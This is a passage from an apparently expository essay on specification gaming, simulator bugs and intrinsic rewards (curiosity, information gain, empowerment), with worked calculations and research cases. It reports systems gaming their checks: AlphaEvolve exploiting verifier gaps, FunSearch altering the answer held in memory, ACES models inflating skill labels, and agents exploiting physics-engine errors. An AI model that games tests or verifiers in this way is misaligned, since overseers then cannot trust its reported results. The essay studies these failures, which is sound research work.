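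MAP-Elites also produced the case that looks most like a physics error. Ecarlat and colleagues (2015) used it to find ways for a simulated robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then locked the gripper shut, expecting only clumsy pushes. Instead, the arm hit the box at an angle that forced the gripper open, and the fingers closed around the box so that the arm could carry it anywhere. Outside the simulator, a gripper held shut by a weak motor would also give way, but one with a mechanical lock might not.

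Go-Explore combined exploration with a task, collecting points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The algorithm records promising places in a game and returns to them to explore further. It found a sequence of actions that let it stay in the treasure room indefinitely and collect unlimited points. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes this as a bug in the game.

The other case best supports the idea that intrinsic rewards lead agents to exploits. Martin Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained agents on NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Besides the task reward, the agents earned an intrinsic reward from a model trained to match a language model's judgments of progress. The task was to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agents succeeded an unprecedented 40 percent of the time, but they did it without leaving the first level. They hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it,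 which made them hallucinate. In NetHack, hallucination makes monsters change their appearance at every step, and sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The software that checked for success detected the right symbol next to the agent and gave the reward.

Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. Klissarov's team suspected that the intrinsic reward had deepened the search and so exposed the agents to rarer parts of the game, which is plausible but a guess about one experiment. Hallucination is part of NetHack, so the fault was in the success check, not in the simulated world. The intrinsic reward was for apparent progress rather than surprise or control.

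None of Dharna's 26 stories or the 62 entries in the copied list clearly describes an agent that found a physics-engine bug while being rewarded for prediction error, empowerment or learning distinct skills. This is weak evidence that such agents avoid bugs, because fewer projects may use these rewards. Suppose 1,000 projects use task rewards, 20 use curiosity, and one in a hundred of each reports an engine bug. The expected number of reports is 10 for task rewards and 0.2 for curiosity, so the curiosity projects would probably report none.

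Bugs may also be harder to notice under these rewards. Feldt knew roughly how well a braking program should do, but a researcher who rewards surprise has no such expectation, so a high score looks like successful exploration. Even if the researcher noticed the bug, it might not qualify for Krakovna's list of clear hacks, because the agent was told to find surprises and found one.

### Surprises that turned out to be real

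An unexpected effect can also be physically real, as Bird and Layzell found in a 2002 experiment that used no simulator. They used an evolutionary algorithm to wire a physical circuit board, hoping to get an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. They left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm, to force the search towards something unusual. A circuit earned points for producing any signal, for matching a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second and for keeping it steady.

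One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Evolution had produced a radio that used the metal tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. The scoring software sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signal looked steady enough over that time.

Although the reward was flawed, the circuit was responding to real radio waves, and it would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers. Adrian Thompson had a similar result in 1997, when he evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to tell two frequencies apart. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of that laboratory. It performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, apparently because they had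 been affecting it electromagnetically. A behaviour that fails in a new setting may therefore depend on a real cause that is missing there, and is not necessarily an artifact.

Mario Krenn had almost the reverse experience, when a simulator gave a correct result that he thought impossible. In 2014 he wrote a program that combined virtual lasers, crystals and beam splitters at random and looked for complex forms of quantum entanglement, in which the properties of several particles are linked. He gave it enough equipment to make two pairs of photons. Each pair could take three linked states, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, but the program found an arrangement with 10.

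After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn worked out what had happened. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, either crystal could produce all the photons, and the two possibilities were in superposition, which added another state. Leonard Mandel's group had demonstrated the underlying technique in 1991, but Krenn had not known about it. His team published a general version in 2017, and several laboratories have since confirmed some of the predictions based on it.

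Krenn's tenth state and Feldt's perfect landings looked alike at first because both beat what an expert thought possible. The researchers could tell them apart only by tracing how each result came about. Feldt's landings came from a numerical overflow, while Krenn's state came from a known physical effect that others could then test in a laboratory.

### Whether the bug is the real problem

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming*, an article for DeepMind, that simulator bugs are relevant outside the laboratory, even though real machines don't run on a physics engine. They discuss the walker that hooked its legs together and slid, which comes from a 2019 video by the YouTube programmer Code Bullet. They see the bug as one form of an underlying problem, a failure of abstraction.

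An abstraction here is a designer's simplified picture of a system. The designer of a walking task thinks of legs as solid objects and doesn't consider what happens when one leg overlaps another. The agent learns from what the software does, so it can exploit any difference between the software and the designer's picture. Physical systems also differ from their designers' pictures of them, and an agent can exploit those differences without any simulator bug.

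A fusion experiment at the Swiss Plasma Center supports this argument. Degrave and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold plasma in place inside a reactor. On the real machine, the network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had doubted was possible. But it did so partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. Nobody had thought to forbid this because no engineer would have used the coils that way. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it.

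The carbon search shows that fixing one bug may not be enough to repair a simulator. Correcting the first impossible result didn't solve the problem, because the physicists' formula covered only the arrangements they had in mind, and the search soon found another impossible result outside that range.

The argument explains why agents find exploits, but it doesn't show whether an effect is real. The sliding walker and the fusion controller both exploited something their designers had overlooked. The walker's slide would disappear on a physical robot, whereas the strained coils did stabilise the plasma. Anyone studying how legs or plasmas behave needs to know which kind of oversight is involved.

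### Automated discovery and leaky checks

The same problem has appeared in systems that search for new mathematics. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to write and revise programs, and keeps those that score best on an automatic checker called a verifier. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the verifier instead of solving the problem. Some gaps appeared when the verifier checked only separate points for a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive.

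A simple example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a verifier has to confirm that a function f is never negative between 0 and 1, and it checks the points 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = cos(2πNx)

equals exactly 1 at every one of those points, so it passes. Halfway between them it equals −1, and it is negative half the time. Adding points helps only until the search finds a function that wiggles faster. The physics engine that missed Cheney's creatures sinking into the floor had the same weakness, because it looked for collisions only at separate moments.

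A stricter verifier can close this gap by also limiting the function's slope. If the slope never exceeds L, the function can fall by at most L/(2N) between a checked point and the midpoint, so it never goes below zero if it is at least L/(2N) at every checked point. The cosine above fails this test because its slope reaches 2πN. It would need to be at least π at each checked point, but it is only 1.

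Some problems avoid this difficulty because a computer can check a proposed solution completely. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. A proposed set is finite, so software can test every combination of three points. FunSearch's results led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound on the size of such sets.

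Even with a perfect mathematical test, the programs could tamper with the checking process. Alex Novikov, a member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues about programs that returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or changed variables they should have left alone. In one case, FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the problem easier.

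These mathematical systems were all designed to solve a set problem, but a system designed to produce variety also exploited its checker. Pourcel and colleagues (2024) built ACES, which uses one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle requires, in order to fill an archive with as many combinations of ten skills as possible. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments claiming that its simple, unrelated code required advanced skills. The second model copied those claims into its labels, so the archive filled up and appeared highly varied. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

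## Why rewards for surprise and control can favour artifacts

The published collections contain no clear case of an agent finding a physics-engine bug while earning a reward for prediction error or control. The reward formulas still give a reason to expect such cases, because they measure how the agent's environment behaves without reference to the system it is meant to represent.

### The rewards as formulas

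A reward for surprise starts from the agent's predictions. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and the environment moves to state s′. The surprisal of that outcome is

surprisal = −log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the agent's model gave to s′ in advance. The logarithm to base 2 gives an answer in bits. An outcome that the model considered certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with a probability of a half has 1 bit, and one with a probability of a sixteenth has 4 bits.

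In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone. They calculated it as the squared distance between the predicted and actual outcomes, which amounts to surprisal if the model's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. In this version, the reward depends on the size of the effect. If a model predicts positions directly and expects a crate to stay put, a 10-metre flight gives the agent 100 times the reward of a 1-metre slide.

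Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

information gain = KL( p(θ | h, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) )

θ is the unknown rules of the environment, and h is everything the agent has seen so far. p(θ | h) is the agent's belief about the rules before it sees s′, and p(θ | h, s′) is its belief afterwards. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If seeing s′ doesn't change the agent's belief, the gain is 0.

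Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, treat information gain as the ideal reward for curiosity, because an agent that maximises it reduces its uncertainty about the rules as fast as possible. It is usually too hard to calculate, since the agent would need a probability for every possible set of rules. Many researchers therefore use learning progress, which compares the model's prediction of s′ before and after it has learned from seeing s′:

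learning progress = log₂ p_after(s′ | s, a) − log₂ p_before(s′ | s, a)

The third reward is for control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a single measure that could replace the many specific things that help different creatures, such as sugar for a bacterium or money for a person. They argued that all of these give their owner more options. Their measure is

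empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

where A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, O is what its sensors register afterwards, and p(a) is the probability with which it chooses each action. I(A; O) is the mutual information between the two, or how much a reading of the sensors reveals about which action the agent took:

I(A; O) = Σ p(a) · p(o | a) · log₂ [ p(o | a) / p(o) ]

The sum runs over every action a and observation o. The term p(o | a) is the probability of o after action a, and p(o) is its overall probability across the agent's mix of actions. If every action leads to the same observations, p(o | a) equals p(o), so the logarithm and the empowerment are both 0. The formula takes the maximum because empowerment describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

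Every probability in these formulas comes from either the agent's model or the environment in which it acts. For an agent in a simulator, the environment's probabilities are T_s, the simulator's transition probabilities. The formulas don't include T_r, the target's transition probabilities. This is partly by design, because Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that depended only on the agent's sensors and actuators. Elmoznino and colleagues refer to the environment's true dynamics, meaning the dynamics of whatever environment the agent is exploring. In a simulator, those are the dynamics of the software, including its bugs.

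Agents can also be wrong about the simulator. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the environment's true probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. If an agent wrongly believes it can launch a crate, its subjective empowerment is too high, but it can discover the error by pressing the crate and seeing that it stays put. This test can't reveal a simulator bug that launches the crate, because the crate flies every time the agent presses it.

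### A push and two glitches

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent can push a crate at any of 16 angles, in three places:

- On the open floor, the crate slides to one of four spots, depending on the angle.
- In the north corner, a bug flings the crate to one of 16 spots, a different one for each angle.
- In the south corner, another bug flings the crate to one of 16 spots at random, whatever the angle.

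The agent knows at the start where the crate might land in each place, and that only the south corner is random. It doesn't yet know where any particular angle sends the crate.

| Reward, in bits | Ordinary push (open floor) | Repeatable glitch (north corner) | Erratic glitch (south corner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, first push | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Surprisal, after learning | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Information gain, first push | 2 | 4 | 0 |
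| Information gain, after learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective empowerment, before learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective empowerment, after learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |

To the agent, the first push on the open floor has four equally likely outcomes, so its surprisal is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In either corner there are 16, so the surprisal is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. For empowerment, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives log₂ N bits for perfect control over N distinguishable states, and 0 for no control. Before learning, the agent's subjective empowerment is 0 everywhere because it doesn't yet know which angle leads to which outcome. Objective empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so from the start it is 2 bits on the open floor, 4 in one corner and 0 in the other.

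The difference between the rewards grows over time. If the agent remembers each result, the 16 angles yield 16 × 2 = 32 bits of surprisal on the open floor and 64 in the north corner, and then nothing more. Surprise therefore rewards the repeatable glitch only until the agent has learned it. The south corner keeps yielding 4 bits on every push, or 4,000 bits over 1,000 pushes. If the reward at every step is instead the agent's empowerment, the north corner yields 4 bits per step for as long as the bug remains, twice as much as the open floor.

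Before learning, an agent rewarded only for subjective empowerment has no reason to try the north corner, because it doesn't yet expect any control there. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, explain that the measure is meant for identifying good places to be once the agent knows how things work nearby, not for exploring, and they regard it as a complement to curiosity. An agent rewarded for surprise as well as control may therefore be the most likely to adopt a repeatable glitch, because it has a reason to try the corner and, once it has learned the glitch, a reason to stay.

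Empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes and ignores their size. A crate that flies 100 metres when pressed and otherwise stays put gives the agent two outcomes, or 1 bit, the same as a light switch. The count also depends on the agent's sensors. If its camera were sharp enough to distinguish 16 resting places on the open floor, one for each angle, the ordinary push would earn 4 bits too. Wilson and colleagues had this problem with a small maze. In the usual software version, the agent also observed its own position, so every action gave a different reading and empowerment was at its maximum from the first step. They had to build a simpler maze to see empowerment change.

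### The noisy-TV problem

The erratic glitch is a case of the noisy-TV problem, because the agent can never learn to predict where the crate will land. Elmoznino and colleagues prove a formula that explains it:

expected surprisal = information gain + noise

The noise term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent had a perfect model of the rules. In the example, the first push in the north corner gives 4 bits of surprisal, all of it learnable, while every push in the south corner gives 4 bits, all of it noise. An agent that receives only the total can't distinguish the two cases.

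Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe two ways the noisy-TV problem arises. The television may already be on, or the agent may have the remote control and switch it on by accident. The second case is particularly troublesome because the agent can then produce a surprise at any time. Burda and colleagues gave agents control over a television in a simulated maze and concluded that an agent able to create randomness can reward itself without making any progress.

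*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid of 900 squares, each of which shows the agent 200 black or white pixels. Half the squares are predictable, while the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. A model's best guess for a random pixel is grey, halfway between black and white, which is always wrong by 0.5. Over 200 pixels, the total error is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, and training cannot reduce it. The error on the predictable squares can fall towards 0, so an agent rewarded for prediction error has less and less reason to visit them.

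Random network distillation, one of the novelty rewards OpenAI tried in the hide-and-seek arena, was meant to avoid this problem. But *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that, in an environment with a television, its rewards were highest at the television. This was also true of a version modified to resist the distraction, although its agents watched the television less.

Real televisions show static too, so static on a screen is not a simulator artifact. It wastes the agent's time but doesn't lead anyone to a false conclusion about the target system. The problem still matters here because the usual remedies filter out erratic glitches but leave repeatable ones.

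Hou and colleagues reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. One network predicts what will happen next, and a second network predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this predicted old error minus the actual new error. When the agent watches a noisy television, the two errors stay about the same, so the reward is about zero. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

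In the worked example, rewarding information gain instead of surprisal lowers the reward in the south corner from 4 bits to 0. The first push in the north corner still earns 4 bits, because the glitch there is repeatable and therefore perfectly learnable. That glitch alone now earns the highest reward on the first push, whereas the two glitches tied under surprisal.

Another remedy changes what the agent's model has to predict. Burda and colleagues tested a network trained to infer which action the agent had taken from two successive views. The network tends to keep the features that the agent can affect and drop the rest, such as leaves blowing in the background. It would also keep a crate that flies because of a bug when the agent presses it. Methods like these favour reliable effects, and people are most likely to mistake a bug for a law of the target system when it works reliably.

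A reward would have to measure information about the target to separate the repeatable glitch from the ordinary push. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the target matches the simulator for pushes on the open floor, but only a 10 percent chance for pushes in the north corner. Where they don't match, the simulator's result gives no information about the real one. The first push on the open floor then gives about 1.9 bits of information about what the same push would do in the target. The first push in the corner gives less than 0.1 bits, even though it gives 4 bits about the simulator. The ordinary push now earns a much higher reward, but only because the engineer supplied the two percentages, which the agent can't work out by acting in the simulator.

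### Why a long search makes a rare bug likely to win

Suppose that 1 percent of the behaviours an agent might try trigger a glitch, and that every glitch scores higher than every real effect. If a search tries n behaviours at random and keeps the best, the winner is a glitch unless all n of them miss. The probability is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 9.6 percent for 10 candidates, 63 percent for 100 and over 99.9 percent for 1,000. The simulator is equally accurate in all three cases.

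Decision analysts know a milder form of this problem as the optimiser's curse. When someone scores many options with random error and chooses the highest, the winning score is usually too high, because the choice favours options whose errors raised their scores. For example, if 100 behaviours are all truly worth 10 points and each measurement has a typical error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 12.5 on average. Robotics researchers call a similar effect simulation optimisation bias, in which a behaviour trained on a limited sample of simulated conditions scores better on that sample than on new conditions.

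Repeating the measurement helps with random errors. If the researcher retests the winner many times, its average score falls back towards 10. But a repeatable glitch gets the same high score in every rerun because the error is in the simulator, not the measurement.

The calculation simplifies how agents learn. They mostly try small variations on what already works, so a thousand attempts may amount to far fewer independent chances to find a glitch. But once an agent finds a glitch that scores well, learning makes the agent repeat and refine it, which random sampling would not do.

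The same argument applies to task rewards, which produced all the clear engine exploits in the collections, including Cheney's soft robots. So intrinsic rewards make the problem worse only if they add a further risk. One possibility is that they reward more glitches.

Most bugs don't increase a task reward. Suppose again that 1 percent of behaviours trigger a glitch, but that only one glitch in ten helps with the task. Then only 0.1 percent of behaviours trigger a helpful glitch, and the probability that a glitch wins among 100 candidates falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Under a reward for control, any bug that gives the agent enough distinguishable outcomes can win. This advantage of task rewards is partly luck, since nobody chose the task to exclude bugs.

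Wilson and colleagues propose calculating empowerment only over the observations that the agent has preferences about, such as whether it gets food. This would bring back some of the filter. A flying crate would then not count unless it affected whether the agent got food. But the agent would also ignore real mechanisms unrelated to food, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to find out how the environment works.

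Rewards for exploration may also expose agents to more bugs by sending them to unfamiliar states. Programmers presumably test a simulator most thoroughly in the situations they expect, so undiscovered errors are likely to be in the unfamiliar states. Klissarov's team offered a similar explanation for the agents that hallucinated the Oracle in NetHack.

Rewarding surprise also works against this bias, because surprise fades and the agent moves on, making many discoveries instead of settling on one. If it has found 1,000 effects and 10 are glitches, 99 percent of its discoveries are real. But if someone sorts the list by effect size and the glitches produce the largest effects, as the calculation assumes, they fill the top ten places, which a researcher is most likely to read.

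### Does more control mean a more accurate causal model?

Some psychologists and computer scientists think that rewarding an agent for control can help it gain causal knowledge. Yiu and colleagues argue that an agent necessarily gains empowerment when it learns an accurate causal model, and that gaining empowerment will lead it to a more accurate model. If they are right, a control reward should lead an agent towards real causes rather than false ones.

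The main argument comes from the interventionist account of causation. Scientists test whether X causes Y by varying X and checking whether Y varies predictably with it. An agent with high empowerment similarly takes varied actions that have predictable outcomes.

The mathematics supports part of this argument. Mutual information alone can't distinguish causes from effects, since a barometer carries as much information about the storm as the storm does about the barometer. But Klyubin and colleagues point out that empowerment differs because its formula lets the agent choose its actions independently of everything else. An agent free to set the barometer's needle would have zero empowerment over the weather.

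Wilson and colleagues' maze is a simple example of knowledge increasing control. The agent can go left, right or to a cue. One of the side arms holds cheese and the other gives a shock, but the agent doesn't know which is which. At first, left and right look the same, so it has only two distinct options and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Once the cue reveals where the cheese is, the agent has three options with different expected results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it enters an arm without looking at the cue, it gets stuck there and its empowerment falls to 0.

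Yiu and colleagues also cite studies of babies. In earlier experiments, researchers used a ribbon to tie a mobile to the feet of babies as young as three months, so that kicking moved the mobile. The babies kept kicking even when they hardly looked at it, and babies in a recent version alternated between kicking and lying still. In a related study, babies smiled and cooed when their own actions produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened independently of them. Yiu and colleagues conclude that the control itself was rewarding.

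Their own first study involved 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants saw three machines on a screen, each of which changed the size of a star dropped into a slot. The first machine always produced the same size, the second produced a size that matched the slot, and the third produced sizes at random. This separates control from variety, because the first machine offers only control, the second offers both, and the third offers only variety.

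The experimenters then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star. 46 percent of the children and 81 percent of the adults correctly picked the new slot on the second machine. When asked which machine they would keep for work, 49 percent of the children and 75 percent of the adults chose the second. When asked which they would keep for play, 59 percent of the adults still chose the second, but the children's choices were spread evenly across the three machines.

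In the second study, each machine varied both the size and the brightness of its stars, but the slot controlled only one of these and the other varied at random. The 66 children and 60 adults tried the machines themselves. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73 percent of the children and 80 percent of the adults chose the one that controlled size. The results for brightness were similar.

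These results show that people notice which relations they can control and use those relations when they need a particular outcome. They are weaker evidence that people seek control for its own sake, because anyone who wants an extra-small star needs the machine that can reliably make one, whether or not they enjoy control. The question about play comes closest to testing whether people prefer control when they have no goal, and the children showed no preference there. Neither study measured whether people who sought more control ended up with more accurate causal models.

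The claim that the two necessarily go together is also too strong. Learning the truth can reduce the control that an agent believes it has. If the agent in the worked example started by believing that the angle mattered in the south corner, its subjective empowerment there might be 4 bits, and it would fall to 0 as its model became more accurate. An agent can also increase its empowerment without learning anything, by walking to a place where it already knows it has more options. Yiu and colleagues accept that people can gain empowerment by building new causal relations as well as by discovering existing ones, and that current formal theories don't fully capture the link.

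### What the model is accurate about

Even if control and accuracy always rose together, the accuracy might concern only the simulator. The star machines, for example, were programs whose rules had no counterpart outside the screen. Participants who learned that the large slot made large stars were right because the program worked that way. If a programming error had made the small slot reliably produce giant stars, participants who learned that would have been right too.

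Yiu and colleagues suggest that there may be no causal structure independent of agents, only relations that support successful interventions. This account makes it hard to require anything more of an agent's causal model. An agent confined to a simulator can intervene only there, so its model may be accurate about those interventions but no others.

This is not a serious problem for their theory of how children learn, because a child who pulls a toy with a stick is acting in the same world where she will later use the stick. The problem appears when researchers apply an idea about children to agents in software.

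Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*. Their agent learns a table of ones and zeros that records which variables affect which others. It then explores by looking for actions that give it more empowerment under this causal model than under an ordinary model that allows every variable to affect every other. It uses the data it collects to improve the table.

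At a later stage, the agent also earns a curiosity bonus:

bonus = KL( P_env ‖ P_causal ) − KL( P_env ‖ P_dense )

P_env is the environment's actual behaviour, P_causal is the causal model's prediction, and P_dense is the ordinary model's prediction. The bonus is high where the causal model is wrong but the ordinary one is right, which keeps the agent from relying too heavily on an incomplete causal model. Cao and colleagues call P_env the ground truth, but it comes from the training environment. If the ordinary model had learned that pressing a crate into a corner affects the crate's height, and the causal model had left out that link, the agent would earn a bonus for making the crate fly. The bonus would treat the missing link as an error to explore, even though the causal model would be correct about the target.

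Whether it matters that these rewards favour artifacts depends on what the environment is for. *DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines causal learning with empowerment for tasks in which actions take effect after a delay, and tests its agents in modified versions of two grid-based game worlds. If these games are not meant to represent any other system, an accurate model of their rules is enough.

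### Real mechanisms are controllable too

A defender of Yiu and colleagues can reply that bugs are rare. Pushing a box moves it in nearly every part of a physics simulator, and dropping, stacking and throwing things are just as reliable. All of these actions earn a reward for control and work in the physical world. A child who seeks control will mostly find real mechanisms, and an agent in a decent simulator should too. This reply is probably right about the typical discovery, and it explains why researchers find intrinsic rewards useful despite the bugs.

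It is less convincing about the best-scoring discovery, because the share of bugs among the highest-scoring effects then matters more than their share among all effects. Suppose 1 percent of behaviours trigger a glitch with the maximum score, and another 5 percent reach the same score by ordinary means. In a long search, the winner is then a glitch about one time in six, and searching longer doesn't change that. The figure of over 99.9 percent depended on the assumption that no real effect could match a glitch.

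That assumption is more plausible for some rewards than for others. Conservation of energy limits how fast a physical creature can swim or how high it can jump, but a simulated creature that exploits an error in the physics engine can exceed the limit, as Sims's twitching swimmers did. A reward for speed or height therefore favours the bug. A reward for prediction error, measured as squared distance, also favours it until the agent has learned to predict the bug's effect.

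An agent with 16 actions can earn at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment in a single step, with or without a bug. If it can also place a box in any of 16 spots by ordinary means, the glitch has no advantage. Bugs gain an advantage when the ordinary mechanics give the agent few distinguishable outcomes, as on the open floor in the example. Rich mechanics should make a control reward safer, although they also give the programmers more opportunities to make mistakes.

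Even when bugs are rare, they can make up a growing share of the remaining surprises as training goes on. Suppose a simulator contains 990 real effects and 10 bugs, so that at first only 1 percent of the possible surprises are bugs. The agent is more likely to meet the real effects by chance, so it tends to learn them first, and an effect it has learned gives no further reward for surprise. By the time it has learned 980 of the real effects and none of the bugs, half of the remaining surprises are bugs.

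## Experiments that reward agents for exploring or for finding causal factors

Several groups have trained agents on rewards of this kind. The agents learned sensible skills, such as lifting and sorting blocks, but the researchers mostly judged them by measures taken from the same simulator, and many simulator artifacts would have passed the same checks. Researchers who test video games have come closer to counting bugs. In the study that gives a count for each reward, curious agents found ten bugs and agents that copied human players found one, but the study did not include an agent trained on the task reward alone for comparison.

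### Causal curiosity

In *Causal Curiosity*, Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2021) wanted agents to learn about their surroundings by experiment. Their agent is given environments that differ in hidden properties, such as the mass of a block, and has to find actions that reveal one difference at a time. Pushing a block along the floor is a poor test of mass, because friction and shape also affect how far it slides. Lifting is better, because friction with the floor doesn't affect whether the block comes up.

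Their definition of a causal factor h has two conditions. First, some sequence of actions a must sort the resulting trajectories into separate clusters when the agent tries it in every environment. The distance between any two trajectories o and o′ from different clusters must exceed a minimum ε:

d(o, o′) > ε

Second, changing the factor from one value v to another value v′ must change what the agent observes:

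p(o | do(h = v), a) ≠ p(o | do(h = v′), a)

Mass passes both tests. If the agent tries to lift every block, the light ones rise and the heavy ones stay on the floor, so the two clusters correspond to low and high mass.

The reward depends on an assumption that independent causes each add information to an outcome, so that an outcome with one cause is simpler to describe than an outcome with several. O is the set of trajectories that a sequence of actions produces, and M is a model that sorts them into two clusters. L(O | M) is the length of the shortest description of the trajectories for someone who already has the model. The agent earns

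reward = −L(O | M)

This is high when every trajectory lies close to one of two typical ones. Taken literally, it would also be high if the agent did nothing and every block stayed put. The version that Sontakke and colleagues actually computed avoids this by including the gap between the clusters:

reward = smallest distance between clusters − largest distance within cluster 1 − largest distance within cluster 2

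The agent plans six control signals at a time. It starts with 30 random plans, tries each one in every environment, and uses the best three to shape the next 30. After ten rounds it has its first experiment, and the two clusters become two groups of environments, perhaps one with light blocks and one with heavy blocks. The agent then looks for a new experiment within each group. With three factors, this takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments and produces eight groups. Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge that the number of experiments grows exponentially with the number of factors.

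A human scientist who wanted to study size would hold mass fixed. The agent can't set a block's mass, so it picks environments whose blocks it has classified as similar in mass. If the first experiment sorts the blocks wrongly, the error carries over into later experiments.

Most of the tests used CausalWorld, a simulator of a three-fingered robot that runs on the PyBullet physics engine. The environments differed in the mass, size and shape of a single block. Agents learned to distinguish masses by grasping and lifting the block, in some runs with the support of a wall, and to distinguish cubes from spheres with a gentle push that made the spheres roll. The experiment depended on what the agent could observe. An agent that received only the block's height learned to lift it, while one that received only its position along a horizontal axis learned to test mass by pushing. In MuJoCo, where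 the agents' own bodies varied in mass, the Half Cheetah agent learned to do a front flip and the Hopper agent learned to hop.

Learning a skill this way took about 2.5 times less data than learning a similar skill from a task reward. Combining the two rewards worked less well, because the task reward favours lifting every block, while the curiosity reward is high only when some blocks rise and others don't.

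Sontakke and colleagues also gave the cluster labels to agents that had to move a block to a set position. These agents trained on blocks of up to 0.5 kilograms and then handled blocks of 0.7 and 0.75 kilograms much better than agents without the labels. Training and testing used the same physics engine. The researchers report no test on a physical robot, and they didn't transfer any behaviour from one simulator to the other.

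### A bug that sorts blocks correctly

Lifting also works outside a simulator, but the definition doesn't require this. Suppose a contact error throws light blocks into the air when a finger presses on a corner, and leaves heavy blocks where they are. The heights in the table are invented, and the difference in height is used as the distance between two trajectories.

| Experiment | Light blocks rise | Heavy blocks rise | Reward |
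|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 18–20 cm | 0–1 cm | 17 − 2 − 1 = 14 |
| Pressing, with a repeatable glitch | 180–200 cm | 0–1 cm | 179 − 20 − 1 = 158 |
| Pressing, with an erratic glitch | 20–200 cm | 0–1 cm | 19 − 180 − 1 = −162 |

The agent earns about eleven times as much reward from the repeatable glitch as from lifting. It earns less from the erratic glitch than from doing nothing, because the light blocks no longer behave alike. Like information gain, this reward filters out noise but still favors the reliable bug.

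An agent that learned the repeatable glitch would still label every block correctly, and its labels would be as useful in later simulated tasks as labels obtained by lifting the blocks. The agent would have found a real factor, mass, through a mechanism that exists only in the software. On a physical robot, pressing on a corner would leave every block on the table, so the agent would conclude that they were all heavy.

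Box surfing could test mass in the same way. A seeker that tried to ride every box would glide on the light ones and might not move the heavy ones, because friction increases with weight. The seeker would sort the boxes correctly, but by a method that fails outside OpenAI's arena.

A factor can also meet the definition without having a counterpart in the target system. For example, halving the time step doubles the speed at which the Baumgarte correction pushes a sunken box out of the floor. If half the environments used the shorter step, an agent that learned to force boxes into the floor could separate the two groups. Changing the time step would change the trajectories, so the time step would meet both conditions for a causal factor.

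Sontakke and colleagues list the frequency of control signals among the causal factors in their environments, alongside gravity and friction. A physical robot also receives control signals at some frequency, so finding that frequency by experiment might be useful. But a physical robot has no physics time step. The researchers varied only mass, size and shape between the block environments, so their agents couldn't have discovered the control frequency or the time step.

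The reward does exclude some artifacts. If a bug throws every block to the same height, whatever its mass, size or shape, the trajectories are alike and the agent gets no reward. A control reward would still reward the agent for exploiting that bug, because the agent could choose whether to set it off.

### Success measured inside the simulator

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, rewarded an agent for prediction errors. The agent is a sphere in a simulated room ten metres square, which contains one or two simple objects and runs on the PhysX physics engine. One network, the world model, infers an action from images taken before and after it. In another version, the world model predicts a compressed form of the next image. A second network, the self-model, predicts the size of the world model's error, and the agent favours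 actions with a large predicted error.

In the first version, the agent learned to predict its own movement and then turned to the objects, which were harder to predict. It had an object in view and close enough to act on in 61.1 percent of frames, compared with 0.40 percent for an agent that trained the same world model but acted at random. Its world model identified the forces on objects with 51.1 percent accuracy, compared with 42.1 percent for the random agent. Its visual features were also better for recognising which of 16 shapes was in view, with 28.5 percent accuracy compared with 12.3 percent.

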